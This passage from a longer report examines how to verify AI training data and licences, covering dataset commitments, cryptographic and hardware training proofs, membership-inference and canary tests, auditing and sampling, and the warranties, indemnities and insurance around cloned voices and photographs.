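Consent statements would make these problems worse, because a full record for the furniture advertisement would contain Jones's legal name, fee and contact details. A credential that proved the market woman's consent by naming her would identify her to everyone who downloaded the picture. It would be safer to put only a reference number in the file and leave the signed release with someone who can show it to a checker with a good reason to ask.

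## Proving what a model was trained on

A developer may hold a valid license for every item in its declared dataset and still have trained the model on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, describes how a developer could do this simply by training first on a privately scraped collection and then on the trust's data. The contracts would be genuine and the declared dataset would match its index, so reading the licenses wouldn't reveal the earlier training. Licenses also can't confirm or refute Anthropic's statement that it kept two pirate libraries out of its commercial models. Checking such claims requires evidence that connects the data to the finished model.

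### Committing to a dataset

A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes a set of data, so the developer can't quietly change the declared dataset later. The usual method is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose the dataset contains four photographs. The developer hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, does the same with c and d, and hashes the two results together to get the root:

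```
              root
             /    \
           ab      cd
          /  \    /  \
         a    b  c    d
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the street-market picture is the third photograph, the developer can prove this by giving the photographer two hashes, d and ab. She hashes her own copy to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof, and the developer could fake one only by breaking the hash function.

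Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. Thirty levels have room for 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 items, so a proof for a billion items needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is

30 × 32 = 960 bytes,

which is shorter than most emails. For the million-image dataset, 20 hashes would be enough.

A valid proof shows that this exact file was in the declared set, but not that anybody licensed it, because the calculation is the same for a pirated book. Some designs hash each item together with its license label, which prevents the developer from changing the label afterwards. But Books3 could have been hashed with its false MIT label, and every proof would have been valid.

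The proof also doesn't show that the developer used nothing else, since the developer decides what goes into the tree. The developer could leave out the market photograph and still train on it. If the developer sorts the entries by hash, it can prove that a file is absent from the tree by showing the two neighboring entries the file would fall between. However, this does little to rule out resized copies, whose hashes would differ.

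### Connecting the data to the model's weights

During training, software repeatedly takes a small batch of training items, measures the model's errors on them, and adjusts the weights slightly. A training proof is meant to show that the released weights were produced by starting from known weights and applying a declared procedure to batches from the committed dataset.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) called the goal of proving what a model was trained on "Proof-of-Training-Data". One of its methods makes the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. Another relies on the model temporarily fitting recent training items unusually well, so saved copies of the weights contain signs of which items it has just seen. These signs can support a claim that the developer used the declared data, but they would still be there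 if the developer had mixed in other material. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this kind of check could not reliably detect added data.

A developer could also keep a log of the training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records a Merkle root for the dataset, the documents used at each step, and a commitment to the resulting weights. Anyone can later check that nobody has altered the ledger, but this doesn't establish that the training happened as recorded.

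Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a stronger system based on zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces a checker that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. The system covers fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset, and works in five stages:

1. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting model and a list of rules, including which licenses are acceptable.
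2. It selects each batch by a method that the checker can either repeat or verify without learning which items it contained.
3. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the software updated the weights correctly.
4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The checker compares the final proof with the commitments and the released model.

To reduce computation, the system covers a common shortcut called LoRA, in which the developer trains only small matrices added to the fixed original weights. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds of proving per step for their smaller standard setting and 31.2 seconds for one with twice the rank, which roughly doubles the number of trainable weights. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in about 0.2 seconds. Their main English dataset has 200,000 examples in batches of 64, so one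 pass takes 3,125 steps and about 14.6 hours of proving in the smaller setting.

It is hard to tell how well this would scale, because Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its parameter count. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does give model sizes, and its proofs took much longer. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and generating the necessary commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the low end of both ranges, proving 200,000 examples one at a time would take about 21 months. Akgül and colleagues had more powerful hardware, but that alone seems unlikely to explain how they proved a batch of 64 examples in 16.8 seconds.

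### What the fine-tuning proof leaves out

The largest gap is that the proof doesn't cover how the starting model was trained. Akgül and colleagues prove what happened between a public model and its fine-tuned version, so their proof would still be valid if the public model had been trained on Books3. A voice-cloning company could likewise prove that it fine-tuned a speech model only on David Jones's licensed recordings, even if the original model had learned from thousands of unlicensed podcasts.

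The checker also has to trust the commitment's contents. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model attacks in which a developer forges or freely chooses the committed dataset, and describes its approach as consistent with other work on training proofs. This is a reasonable division of labor for cryptographers, but it means someone else has to investigate the licenses.

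Within those limits, if every step has a proof, the developer can't slip an undeclared photograph into a batch, because the resulting weights would no longer match. When Akgül and colleagues altered settings such as the learning rate in some test runs, the proofs failed.

The method reduces accuracy slightly because proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software has to round the model's calculations. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by between 2.2% and 2.9% in the main English tests.

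### Replaying a sample of the steps

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, is the most promising successor. It keeps a signed log while the model trains instead of proving every step. Each entry contains hashes of the batch and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. A separate program on the developer's machine repeats a random sample of the steps (1% in their tests) and compares the results with the log.

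This has low enough overhead to use while training a model from scratch. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests at the largest size, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A checker can also use the log to test whether a particular piece of data was in the training run.

How likely the replay is to catch a cheat depends on how many steps the cheat affects. If the developer adds undeclared items to *k* batches and the program repeats each step with a 1% chance, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

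| Batches with undeclared items | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 460 | 99% |

A developer would almost certainly fail to hide a million scraped pictures mixed into thousands of batches, but could probably hide the street-market photograph in a single batch. Liu and Sharma concentrated on amounts of data large enough to "poison" a model, or deliberately change its behavior, and detected those with near certainty. Copyright and consent disputes can concern one item, which the method is much less likely to detect unless the program repeats far more steps.

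The system also assumes that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter the checking program, even though it runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make these attacks difficult, and call the assumption an engineering one. It seems adequate for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard for research models, but a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have more reason to attack the program.

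In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical means existed to check developers' claims about training runs for the largest models. They propose a method that combines commitments, random challenges, and devices that record traffic between the computers in a data center. They project that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take around 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover some common types of model.

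### Hardware attestation

Another approach relies on the processor. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change through ordinary software. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection from the main processor to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI training. Without protected GPUs, training a large model entirely inside the protected area is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026).

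*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses these chips to produce a record of training. Its software hashes the dataset, the settings and the finished model, and the processor signs all the hashes together. Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could swap files after the software had hashed them. The software therefore hashes each item while reading it, using a method that gives the same combined hash whatever the order of the items.

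The tests included training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuning models with roughly 4 to 8 billion. The extra measurements added less than 11% to the time for common operations. Some tasks that mostly read data were much slower. For example, calculating statistics for a large collection on disk took 577 minutes instead of 332.

The collection was BookCorpus, a widely used dataset with no declared license. A signed record could therefore describe the training data accurately and still give a buyer no reason to think the authors had agreed to its use.

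A checker who accepts the record has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built the chips correctly. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through things such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing because the developer under examination may own the data center, whereas a cloud provider has little interest in any one customer's program. Somebody also has to read the training program, because a signed hash identifies the code without showing whether it downloads extra data.

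One advantage of attestation is that it can work for services that never release their models. An advertising agency that receives only an audio file can't compare the model's weights with a training record. But the method developed by Chantasantitam and colleagues can also produce an attestation that a particular model generated a particular output. If the cloning service supplied both attestations, the agency could trace the furniture advertisement to the model, and then to the dataset.

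### Testing a finished model

All these methods require the developer's cooperation before training starts. Once a model has been trained, an outsider may have only the model to examine. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular item was in the model's training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model predicts that text much better than similar texts it was not trained on, the tester infers that the text was probably in the training data.

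Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should measure how many training items a test finds while wrongly flagging at most about 0.1% of other items, because an average accuracy score can hide poor performance on this measure. Most earlier tests did poorly on it. Their own test found ten times as many training items as earlier tests at low error rates, but it compares the model with others trained with and without the item, and training those would be very expensive for a large language model.

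*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives further reasons why it is hard to tell what a large model was trained on. Each item leaves only a faint trace among trillions of words, and suitable comparison data is hard to build. Much online text is also repeated or nearly repeated, so a text outside the training set may closely resemble one inside it. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found that existing tests barely beat random guessing in most of their experiments on language models. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues got better results with stronger tests. But given one item from the training set and one from outside it, those tests still picked out the training item less than 70% of the time under practical conditions.

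Near-copies are a particular problem in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag items that closely resemble a training item. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result to a jury, and the developer responding by citing the test's error rate on near-copies. If a second photographer stood beside the first at the street market, a test might flag both pictures even though the developer trained on only one.

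### Why the error rate is hard to establish

Suppose the photographer's test flags her picture. A judge would want to know how often the test would flag the picture if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring this directly would require training the same model many times without the picture, which is too expensive for a large model and impossible without the developer's data.

Testers therefore compare the disputed item with items the developer couldn't have used, often ones published after training ended. But an article from late 2026 may mention people and events that were unknown when the developer collected its data, so the model will predict it less well than an article from 2024, even if it has seen neither. The tester could mistake this effect of age for evidence that the model was trained on the older article.

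Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such proofs are unsound because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often they falsely indicate that a model was trained on someone's data. Recent benchmarks such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) are designed to control for other differences between training items and comparison items, which makes it easier to tell which tests work. But a test that does well on a benchmark could still be unreliable for a photographer whose pictures have no fair comparison set.

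*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of flagged items that the model was not trained on. That share can be high even when a test rarely flags unused items. For example, an agency might test a million photographs, of which a developer used 10,000. A test that finds 5% of the used photographs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 500 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

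Limiting that share would help the agency decide whether to investigate the developer. It would help an individual photographer less, because a limit of 5% wrong results across a large group doesn't mean each result is 95% certain. The guarantee would probably also depend on having suitable unused items for comparison, which is the original difficulty.

### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence potentially sound. One is a canary, a marker text that the owner chooses at random and plants before the developer collects the data. The photographer could generate 1,000 random sentences of the same form, publish one beside her picture, and keep the other 999 secret. She would later measure how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 sentences.

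If the developer never used her page, the published sentence is no different from the others as far as the model is concerned. The chance that it ranks first is

1 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

The 999 secret sentences are a fair comparison set because only chance decided which sentence she published. She should record all of them with a dated commitment, so nobody can accuse her of inventing bad alternatives afterwards. She should also disclose every model she tested, because testing 50 models that had not used her page would carry about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

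The second kind of evidence is watermarked data, which carries a random pattern spread across many items. Because the test can combine a weak signal from each item, this method could suit a publisher with a large archive better than a single photographer.

Both methods have to be in place before the data is collected, so they can't help with books that a developer downloaded years ago. A developer may filter out odd sentences or use the page too few times for the model to learn the marker. A positive result shows only that the developer used some copy of the marked text. It wouldn't prove that the developer used the photographer's picture, because the developer could have discarded the picture and trained on the page's words.

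The tester also needs precise scores from the model, which many commercial services don't reveal. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide them. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds. The method doesn't connect the model to a dataset, and Liang and colleagues think proving the whole training process of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. But the method could let a reluctant developer take part in a marker test while keeping its model secret.

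### Verbatim extraction

The third kind of evidence is extraction, in which the tester gets the model to reproduce a long passage from the disputed work. This is easier to explain to a judge than a statistical score. Suppose a model with no knowledge of a novel had a generous one-in-two chance of guessing each next word. It would produce a particular 50-word passage about once in

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ attempts.

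A model's reproduction of a passage is evidence that the author's words were in its training data only if the passage is distinctive and the tester didn't include it in the prompt. Even then, the model may have learned the passage from a review or a pirated copy rather than the edition the author has in mind, so the test doesn't show where the developer got the words or whether the developer had a license for that source.

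Failing to extract a passage from a model is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. A model may learn from a book without being able to reproduce it, and a company can add filters that block long quotations. Extraction is also less useful for voices. If a speech generator sounds like David Jones, it may have learned from his recordings or from those of another actor with a similar voice. If it reproduced a particular recording, including the pauses and background noise, that would be much stronger evidence that the recording was used.

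### Inspection by courts and auditors

The most direct way to prove what a model was trained on is to examine the developer's records. In a lawsuit, a court can order the developer to let the other side see them, but usually only after the claim survives an early motion to dismiss. The people with the least information can find it hard to get that far, as the actors did with their copyright claim over Lovo's training.

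To find out whether the market photograph was in the training data, an inspector needs the final dataset, its earlier versions, the download logs and the filtering code, because the developer may have deleted files after training. The inspector should search for images by digital fingerprint and for text by looking for passages that partly match.

To confirm that this data produced the released model, the auditor has to repeat some of the training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this with fine-tuned language models. The developer seals its records before learning which steps the auditor will choose. The auditor then restores a saved state and runs the selected steps again. This requires the saved weights, the optimizer's internal values, the random-number state, the learning schedule and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, the repeated steps may not match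 the records even when the developer is honest.

The number of checks also matters. In a run of 200 steps, checking 10 at random has a 5% chance of selecting a single false step and about a 41% chance of selecting at least one of ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual reported measurements. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of cheating, but increased it by 38% for another that left few unusual measurements. Their prototype checks hashes of the batches but has no inclusion proofs, so an auditor would still have to show that those batches came from the licensed dataset.

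Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Training data may contain personal information or material under confidential licenses, and the weights may be a company's most valuable asset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using trusted third parties with a legal duty of secrecy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more technical option called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on the committed material, such as a search for near-copies of the market photograph, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct.

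Certifiers could use similar methods. A nonprofit that now reviews a developer's written submission could require a dated commitment to the dataset and rerun a few training steps, which would make it harder for the developer to leave out a source. For a fine-tuned model, it would also need records from the base model's developer.

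## Deciding how much to check and who bears the loss

Even with full access to a developer's records, an auditor can't investigate a million licenses. At the Anthropic settlement's rate of $31 a work, checking 300 photographs would cost $9,300. The auditor therefore has to choose which licenses to examine. Contracts and insurance then determine who pays for any problems the checks miss.

### What a random sample shows

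Audit sampling means testing some items in a group to judge the whole group. If 1% of the photographs lack a valid license, each random pick has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that 300 picks include at least one bad license is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 300 photographs can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the photographs in the dataset are unlicensed. In a million-image dataset, nearly 10,000 could still be unlicensed. The 1% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

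This assumes that the auditor recognizes a bad license. If the auditor spots only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%. If the auditor reads only labels, the chance may be zero, because every book in Books3 came with an MIT label. Auditors call the possibility of such mistakes nonsampling risk. It remains even if they examine every item, according to *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of American public companies.

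A sample also can't reveal anything missing from the list it came from. To find unrecorded debts, auditors look at later payments, not at the list of recorded debts. Someone looking for undeclared training data should likewise sample the download logs instead of the dataset's index.

Missing documents can change the result. Suppose that 285 of the 300 licenses are sound, three are invalid and 12 have no paperwork. The failure rate is about 1% if the auditor ignores those 12 and 5% if the auditor counts them as failures, so a buyer willing to accept 3% would accept the licenses in the first case and reject them in the second. In that situation, the PCAOB standard requires auditors to consider other ways of checking the items. They also have to consider why the documents are missing, since the reason may affect how far they trust the managers.

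### When to check by source or value

The street-market photograph has a 0.03% chance of being in a sample of 300. If it isn't in the sample, a clean result makes it somewhat more likely that the picture is licensed, but provides no evidence about this photographer or the woman in the picture. An average may be enough for a company deciding whether to buy the dataset, but it won't help much if the photographer sues, because she will ask for the license to her own picture.

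Random samples also tend to miss small suppliers. If 999,000 of the photographs come from one agency and 1,000 from strangers' accounts, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of the strangers' pictures. It would be better to read the agency's contract, check whether its pictures appear in the schedule, and sample the strangers' pictures separately. Because a few datasets account for most missing licenses, investigating one source can also establish whether thousands of items are licensed.

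Auditors examine an item individually if a single error in it could cause an unacceptable loss. The voice in the furniture advertisement is one such item, because the whole campaign depends on one person's agreement. In the dataset, such items might include pictures with recognizable faces and works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office, whose owners may be able to claim statutory damages.

### Warranties and indemnities

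A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true, such as "we own these photographs". An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a statement like that proves false. A cap limits how much the supplier pays, and exclusions list losses the supplier doesn't have to cover. These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so a photographer who never gave permission can still sue the developer, who then has to recover the money from the supplier.

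In Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, the lawyer Sergei Tokmakov recommends that buyers of training data ask for four warranties:

- The supplier owns the data or has the right to license it.
- Training on it as agreed does not infringe anyone's intellectual property.
- The supplier collected it lawfully.
- Nobody in the data has used an opt-out right that would prevent the training.

Most suppliers can't honestly give the fourth, so Tokmakov would accept a promise that the supplier knows of no opt-outs. None of the four clearly covers the right of publicity, so a developer buying pictures of people should probably add one that does. Tokmakov also asks for a provenance file listing the data's sources, collection dates and consents. Suppliers resist this, and the usual compromise is to provide a summary at signing and the full file if somebody sues.

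An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay. Even if Lovo had indemnified its subscribers, its bankruptcy would probably have left them to pay most of a large judgment themselves.

### What Getty Images, Adobe and ElevenLabs promise

Under its April 2026 terms, Getty Images (2026) gives a copyright warranty for nearly all its stock pictures, but its promises about the people in them vary. For royalty-free pictures not marked "editorial", it warrants that licensed use won't violate anyone's privacy or publicity rights. It makes the same promise for pictures licensed for a specific use only if it has told the customer that a model release exists. Editorial pictures generally have no releases, so an agency that wanted to put the market woman in an advertisement would have to get her consent itself.

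Getty Images forbids AI training under this license without its specific authorization. It also gives no warranty that people who signed model releases agreed to AI uses, so a developer who buys training rights should ask to see the release wording. These terms set no dollar limit on the indemnity, but they exclude lost profits, losses caused by the customer's changes to the content or the context in which the customer uses it, and continued use after notice of a claim.

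The same indemnity applies to pictures from Getty Images' AI image generator. *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* advertises protection "starting at $50,000 USD per generated image". The indemnity doesn't cover claims that arise because a customer used a real person's name or likeness in a prompt without permission.

Adobe (2026) disclaims all warranties on the output of its generative tools, but indemnifies business customers on certain plans for images from its own Firefly models. The indemnity covers copyright, trademark, publicity and privacy claims, up to $10,000 per output or group of related claims. US statutory damages can reach $150,000 for one work, so a customer could still lose far more than Adobe would cover. Adobe also excludes claims that arise from modifying an image, combining it with other material or using it in a particular context. Most advertisements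 add at least a slogan and a logo, so a customer should ask how Adobe applies that exclusion.

Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) includes copyright and patent claims involving other companies' models but doesn't list publicity rights. It also excludes images that the customer should have known were likely to infringe. A customer who ignores an obvious warning could therefore lose the protection, so customers have some reason to check.

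With voice cloning, the customer makes the promise to the vendor. ElevenLabs's (2026) terms for most users outside Europe require customers to warrant that the voice model won't violate anyone's rights, and the company disclaims any duty to review uploads. Customers also give the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use the recordings to improve its services. The sample consent record for the furniture advertisement forbids training other voices. An agency using ElevenLabs would therefore have to opt out of training before uploading the actor's recordings, because opting out doesn't affect earlier uses.

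### Film insurance that requires clearance

Film producers buy errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance against claims such as copyright infringement, defamation and invasion of privacy. IDA, a documentary filmmakers' association, notes that distributors and financiers often require it. A producer who can't get insurance may therefore be unable to sell the film.

The *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011) is old but gives a good idea of what insurers ask. The producer has to trace the origin of the story, obtain a copyright report unless the work is original and unpublished, and clear the music. Recognizable living people must sign releases, unless they appear only in a crowd or fleetingly in the background. The producer needs releases from the heirs or representatives of the dead. The producer also agrees to get written warranties and indemnities from anyone who supplies content.

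If any of these answers misstates an important fact, the insurer can rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The policy also covers only claims made and reported while it is in force, so it might not help if an actor discovers a clone years later. Legal fees come out of the same limit as damages, so if a producer has $1 million of cover and the lawyers cost $300,000, only $700,000 is left for the person who sued.

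Insurers haven't settled how to treat AI. In July 2026 the insurer CFC changed its media policy so that using AI to make content doesn't by itself prevent a claim (Recamara, 2026, *CFC extends affirmative AI cover to media policy, completing wider portfolio rollout*). But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. Even without an obvious AI exclusion, insurers may narrow the cover through definitions or application questions, according to the law firm Fenwick. An agency should get written confirmation that its policy covers cloned voices.

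Tyler Peterson, an underwriter at the insurer Hiscox, advises companies to keep the same clearance procedures for AI content, according to IA Magazine's *How AI is Changing the Need for Media Liability Coverage*. *Blurring the lines of creativity*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that using an AI model may make it harder for a producer accused of copying to argue that nobody involved had access to the earlier work.

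### When insurance replaces checking

Suppose an advertisement has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 claim, and a $500 check would halve that chance. The check reduces an uninsured agency's expected loss by $2,000, which is more than the check costs. If the agency has a policy with a $10,000 deductible, the check reduces its own expected loss by only $100, and the insurer saves the other $1,900. Unless the insurer requires the check or lowers the premium for agencies that do it, the agency has a financial reason to skip it.

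Insurers could in principle set premiums according to how carefully each customer checks, but they have little loss data for doing so. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Insurers can instead require specific evidence before cover starts, as film insurers do, without relying on loss statistics.

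Some AI insurance may involve less checking. The startup Testudo planned a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo would not insure developers who customize AI models, so it may have relied on choosing safer customers instead. That could protect the insurer, but it would not help find an actor who never consented.

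A provider's indemnity can encourage checking if the provider has to review an image before covering it. In 2023 Shutterstock offered business customers an indemnity for AI images on request, after a human review. That made sense because the company knew more about its generator than its customers did. But a reviewer who sees only the finished image can't tell whether everyone in the training data consented to being included.

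Insurance is useful for the risk that remains after a reasonable check, but it is a poor substitute for asking the actor, because a later payout can't undo a broadcast.

### Checking the voice and the photograph

The table sets out the whole procedure.

| Link | Evidence to get | Likely failure | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is the one described | Service's log or content credential for the audio; match with the photographer's own copy | A product name hides the speaker; the picture at the link has changed | Don't use the file under that record |
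| The grantor held the right | Actor's contract with the service; early publication of the picture | The service resells rights it never had; a stranger uploaded the picture | Ask the actor or photographer, or replace the item |
| Other holders agreed | Permission for the source recordings and script; the woman's release, where required | A studio owns the recordings; nobody asked the woman | Get the permission or leave the item out |
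| The grant is authentic | Confirmation through an independent contact; archived license page | Forged release; label added by a later uploader | Treat the item as unlicensed |
| The grant covers this use and is in force | Full terms and a dated status check | Research recordings used in advertising; consent expired or withdrawn | Limit the use or get new consent |
| Only agreed material was used | List of source recordings; training logs or proofs | Undeclared data, especially in the base model | Record "unverified"; get an indemnity or choose another supplier |

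For the voice, the agency should talk to the actor first, because if he refuses, the other checks are unnecessary. It should ask the cloning service who the actor is, then contact David Jones through his union and ask what he agreed to. If the service won't identify him, the agency should choose another voice.

Suppose Jones describes the agreement set out in the sample consent record. The agency compares his answer with the signed terms, confirms that he approved the script, and asks the service to confirm that it made the clone from the four agreed files. It also checks that no studio owns those files. It can't easily find out what data the service used to train its base model, so it records that point as unverified and asks for an indemnity. Before each week's broadcasts, it checks that Jones hasn't withdrawn his consent. These checks might take one person a day, which seems reasonable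 for a campaign that pays him $2,000.

The developer can't spend a day on each of a million photographs. It first removes exact duplicates and items with clear refusals, then groups the rest by source. The market picture falls into a group posted by individual photographers under open licenses. The developer looks for an archived copy of the original page and an earlier publication under the photographer's name, and writes to her if the two don't match.

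If the picture came through an agency, the developer would also need the photographer's contract with that agency. These contracts can be less clear than they look. *Getty v Stability AI exclusive copyright licences and clickwrap signatures* (Sookman, 2025) describes a contributor agreement that granted "exclusive" rights to "Getty Images", which the contract defined to include a group of companies. The court found that the agreement licensed several parties, which mattered because Getty was relying on such agreements to show that it could sue.

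Nobody knows the market woman's name, so the developer can't ask for her consent. If it is training a model to recognize fruit, it might reasonably conclude that the law doesn't require her consent, and record "consent unknown". It could also blur her face if the license allows changes. It should leave the picture out if it is training a face-recognition system or a generator that might reproduce her face, since one photograph in a million is easy to replace before training.

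The developer of a finished model may depend on other companies' records. Getty Images (2026) lists a model from another company, Bria, as a dependency of its image generator and refers readers to Bria's training summary. A buyer checking the last link in the license chain would have to read both companies' documents.

### Three designs for a shared system

Each agency and developer could repeat this work, or they could share the results in one of three ways. They could keep a central registry of people, works and permissions. They could attach a signed credential to each file, with a link to a live record of whether consent is still in force. Or they could keep the terms in private contracts and let auditors inspect their records.

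| | Central registry | Credentials with live lookup | Private contracts with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anyone who enrolls, including for old files | Mostly new files that keep their credentials | Companies that sign, and their suppliers |
| False claims | One bad entry can mislead every user | The signer is identifiable but may be wrong | The supplier pays, if it can |
| Revocation | Reaches users who search again | Fast, if users query the link | Each company has to tell the next |
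| Privacy | Puts many people's data in one place | Can hide the terms, but may reveal who is checking | Keeps terms private, even from the people affected |
| Cost | High for identity checks, low per search | Signing software and a long-lived lookup service | Lawyers and auditors for each deal |
| Duty to check | Needs a law or contract | Needs a law or contract | Contract can impose it on the parties |

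The credential seems best for the cloned voice. Jones is a known person with one agreement that may end early, and the radio station needs a yes or no for a particular date. The lookup can provide that without disclosing his fee. The main condition is that the station must refuse to broadcast if the result is "withdrawn". A contract with the agency could require this.

For the million photographs, most of which have no credential, contracts with the main sources would help more than a registry. A developer can investigate one agency and then test its records, whereas a registry would need an entry for every picture. But audit rights usually protect the company that wrote the contract. Getty Images, for instance, may inspect its customers' records and charge them for the audit if they have underpaid by 5% or more. Its standard license gives customers no matching right to inspect its releases,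 so a dataset buyer should negotiate one.

A central registry could be the best way to find people, although it is weakest as proof of a license. It could hold a contact address, general refusals and links to lookup services, and it could alert actors to new filings. The parties would keep the full agreements. Such a registry would need less sensitive data than a complete registry of contracts, and a mistaken entry would do less damage.

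The company that makes the clone or assembles the dataset should bear most of the duty to check, because it can still easily leave an item out. A later user, like a radio station, could rely on a current lookup result unless it noticed a warning sign, such as a famous voice at a very low price. If every later user had to repeat the full check, most would probably just demand another indemnity.

### Large companies, small creators and small developers

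Large rightsholders have good reasons to prefer private contracts. They already employ lawyers, their prices stay confidential, and they can sue a supplier that breaks a warranty. Large developers want a conclusive check so that they don't pay for a license and then face a claim from someone the seller forgot. Compulsory central registration could give both groups extra work without making their existing agreements safer.

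Licensing by contract puts small creators at a disadvantage. If the legal work for a license costs $10,000, it adds 10 cents per picture for an agency licensing 100,000 pictures, but $200 per picture for a photographer licensing 50. Developers will tend to buy from the agency even if the photographer's pictures are better. A free registry entry and a standard license would make her pictures cheaper to license, as long as she could prove her identity without buying special software.

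Indemnities can be particularly harsh for freelancers. Film insurers expect producers to collect them from everyone who supplies content, so an actor paid $400 might promise to cover a loss hundreds of times larger. It would be fairer to limit the actor's liability for an honest mistake to the fee and leave the rest of the risk with a company that can insure it. Someone who knowingly sells another person's voice shouldn't get that limit.

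A small developer has the same problem with fixed costs. A $20,000 audit adds a fifth of a cent per item to a dataset of 10 million recordings, but $4 per item to a dataset of 5,000. Exempting small developers altogether would be risky, because a model made by two people can copy a voice as well as one made by a large company. Public access to investigations of data sources and some free registry searches would help more. The checks could also depend on the use, with a light review for a model that recognizes fruit and direct confirmation from the speaker for any model that clones a voice.
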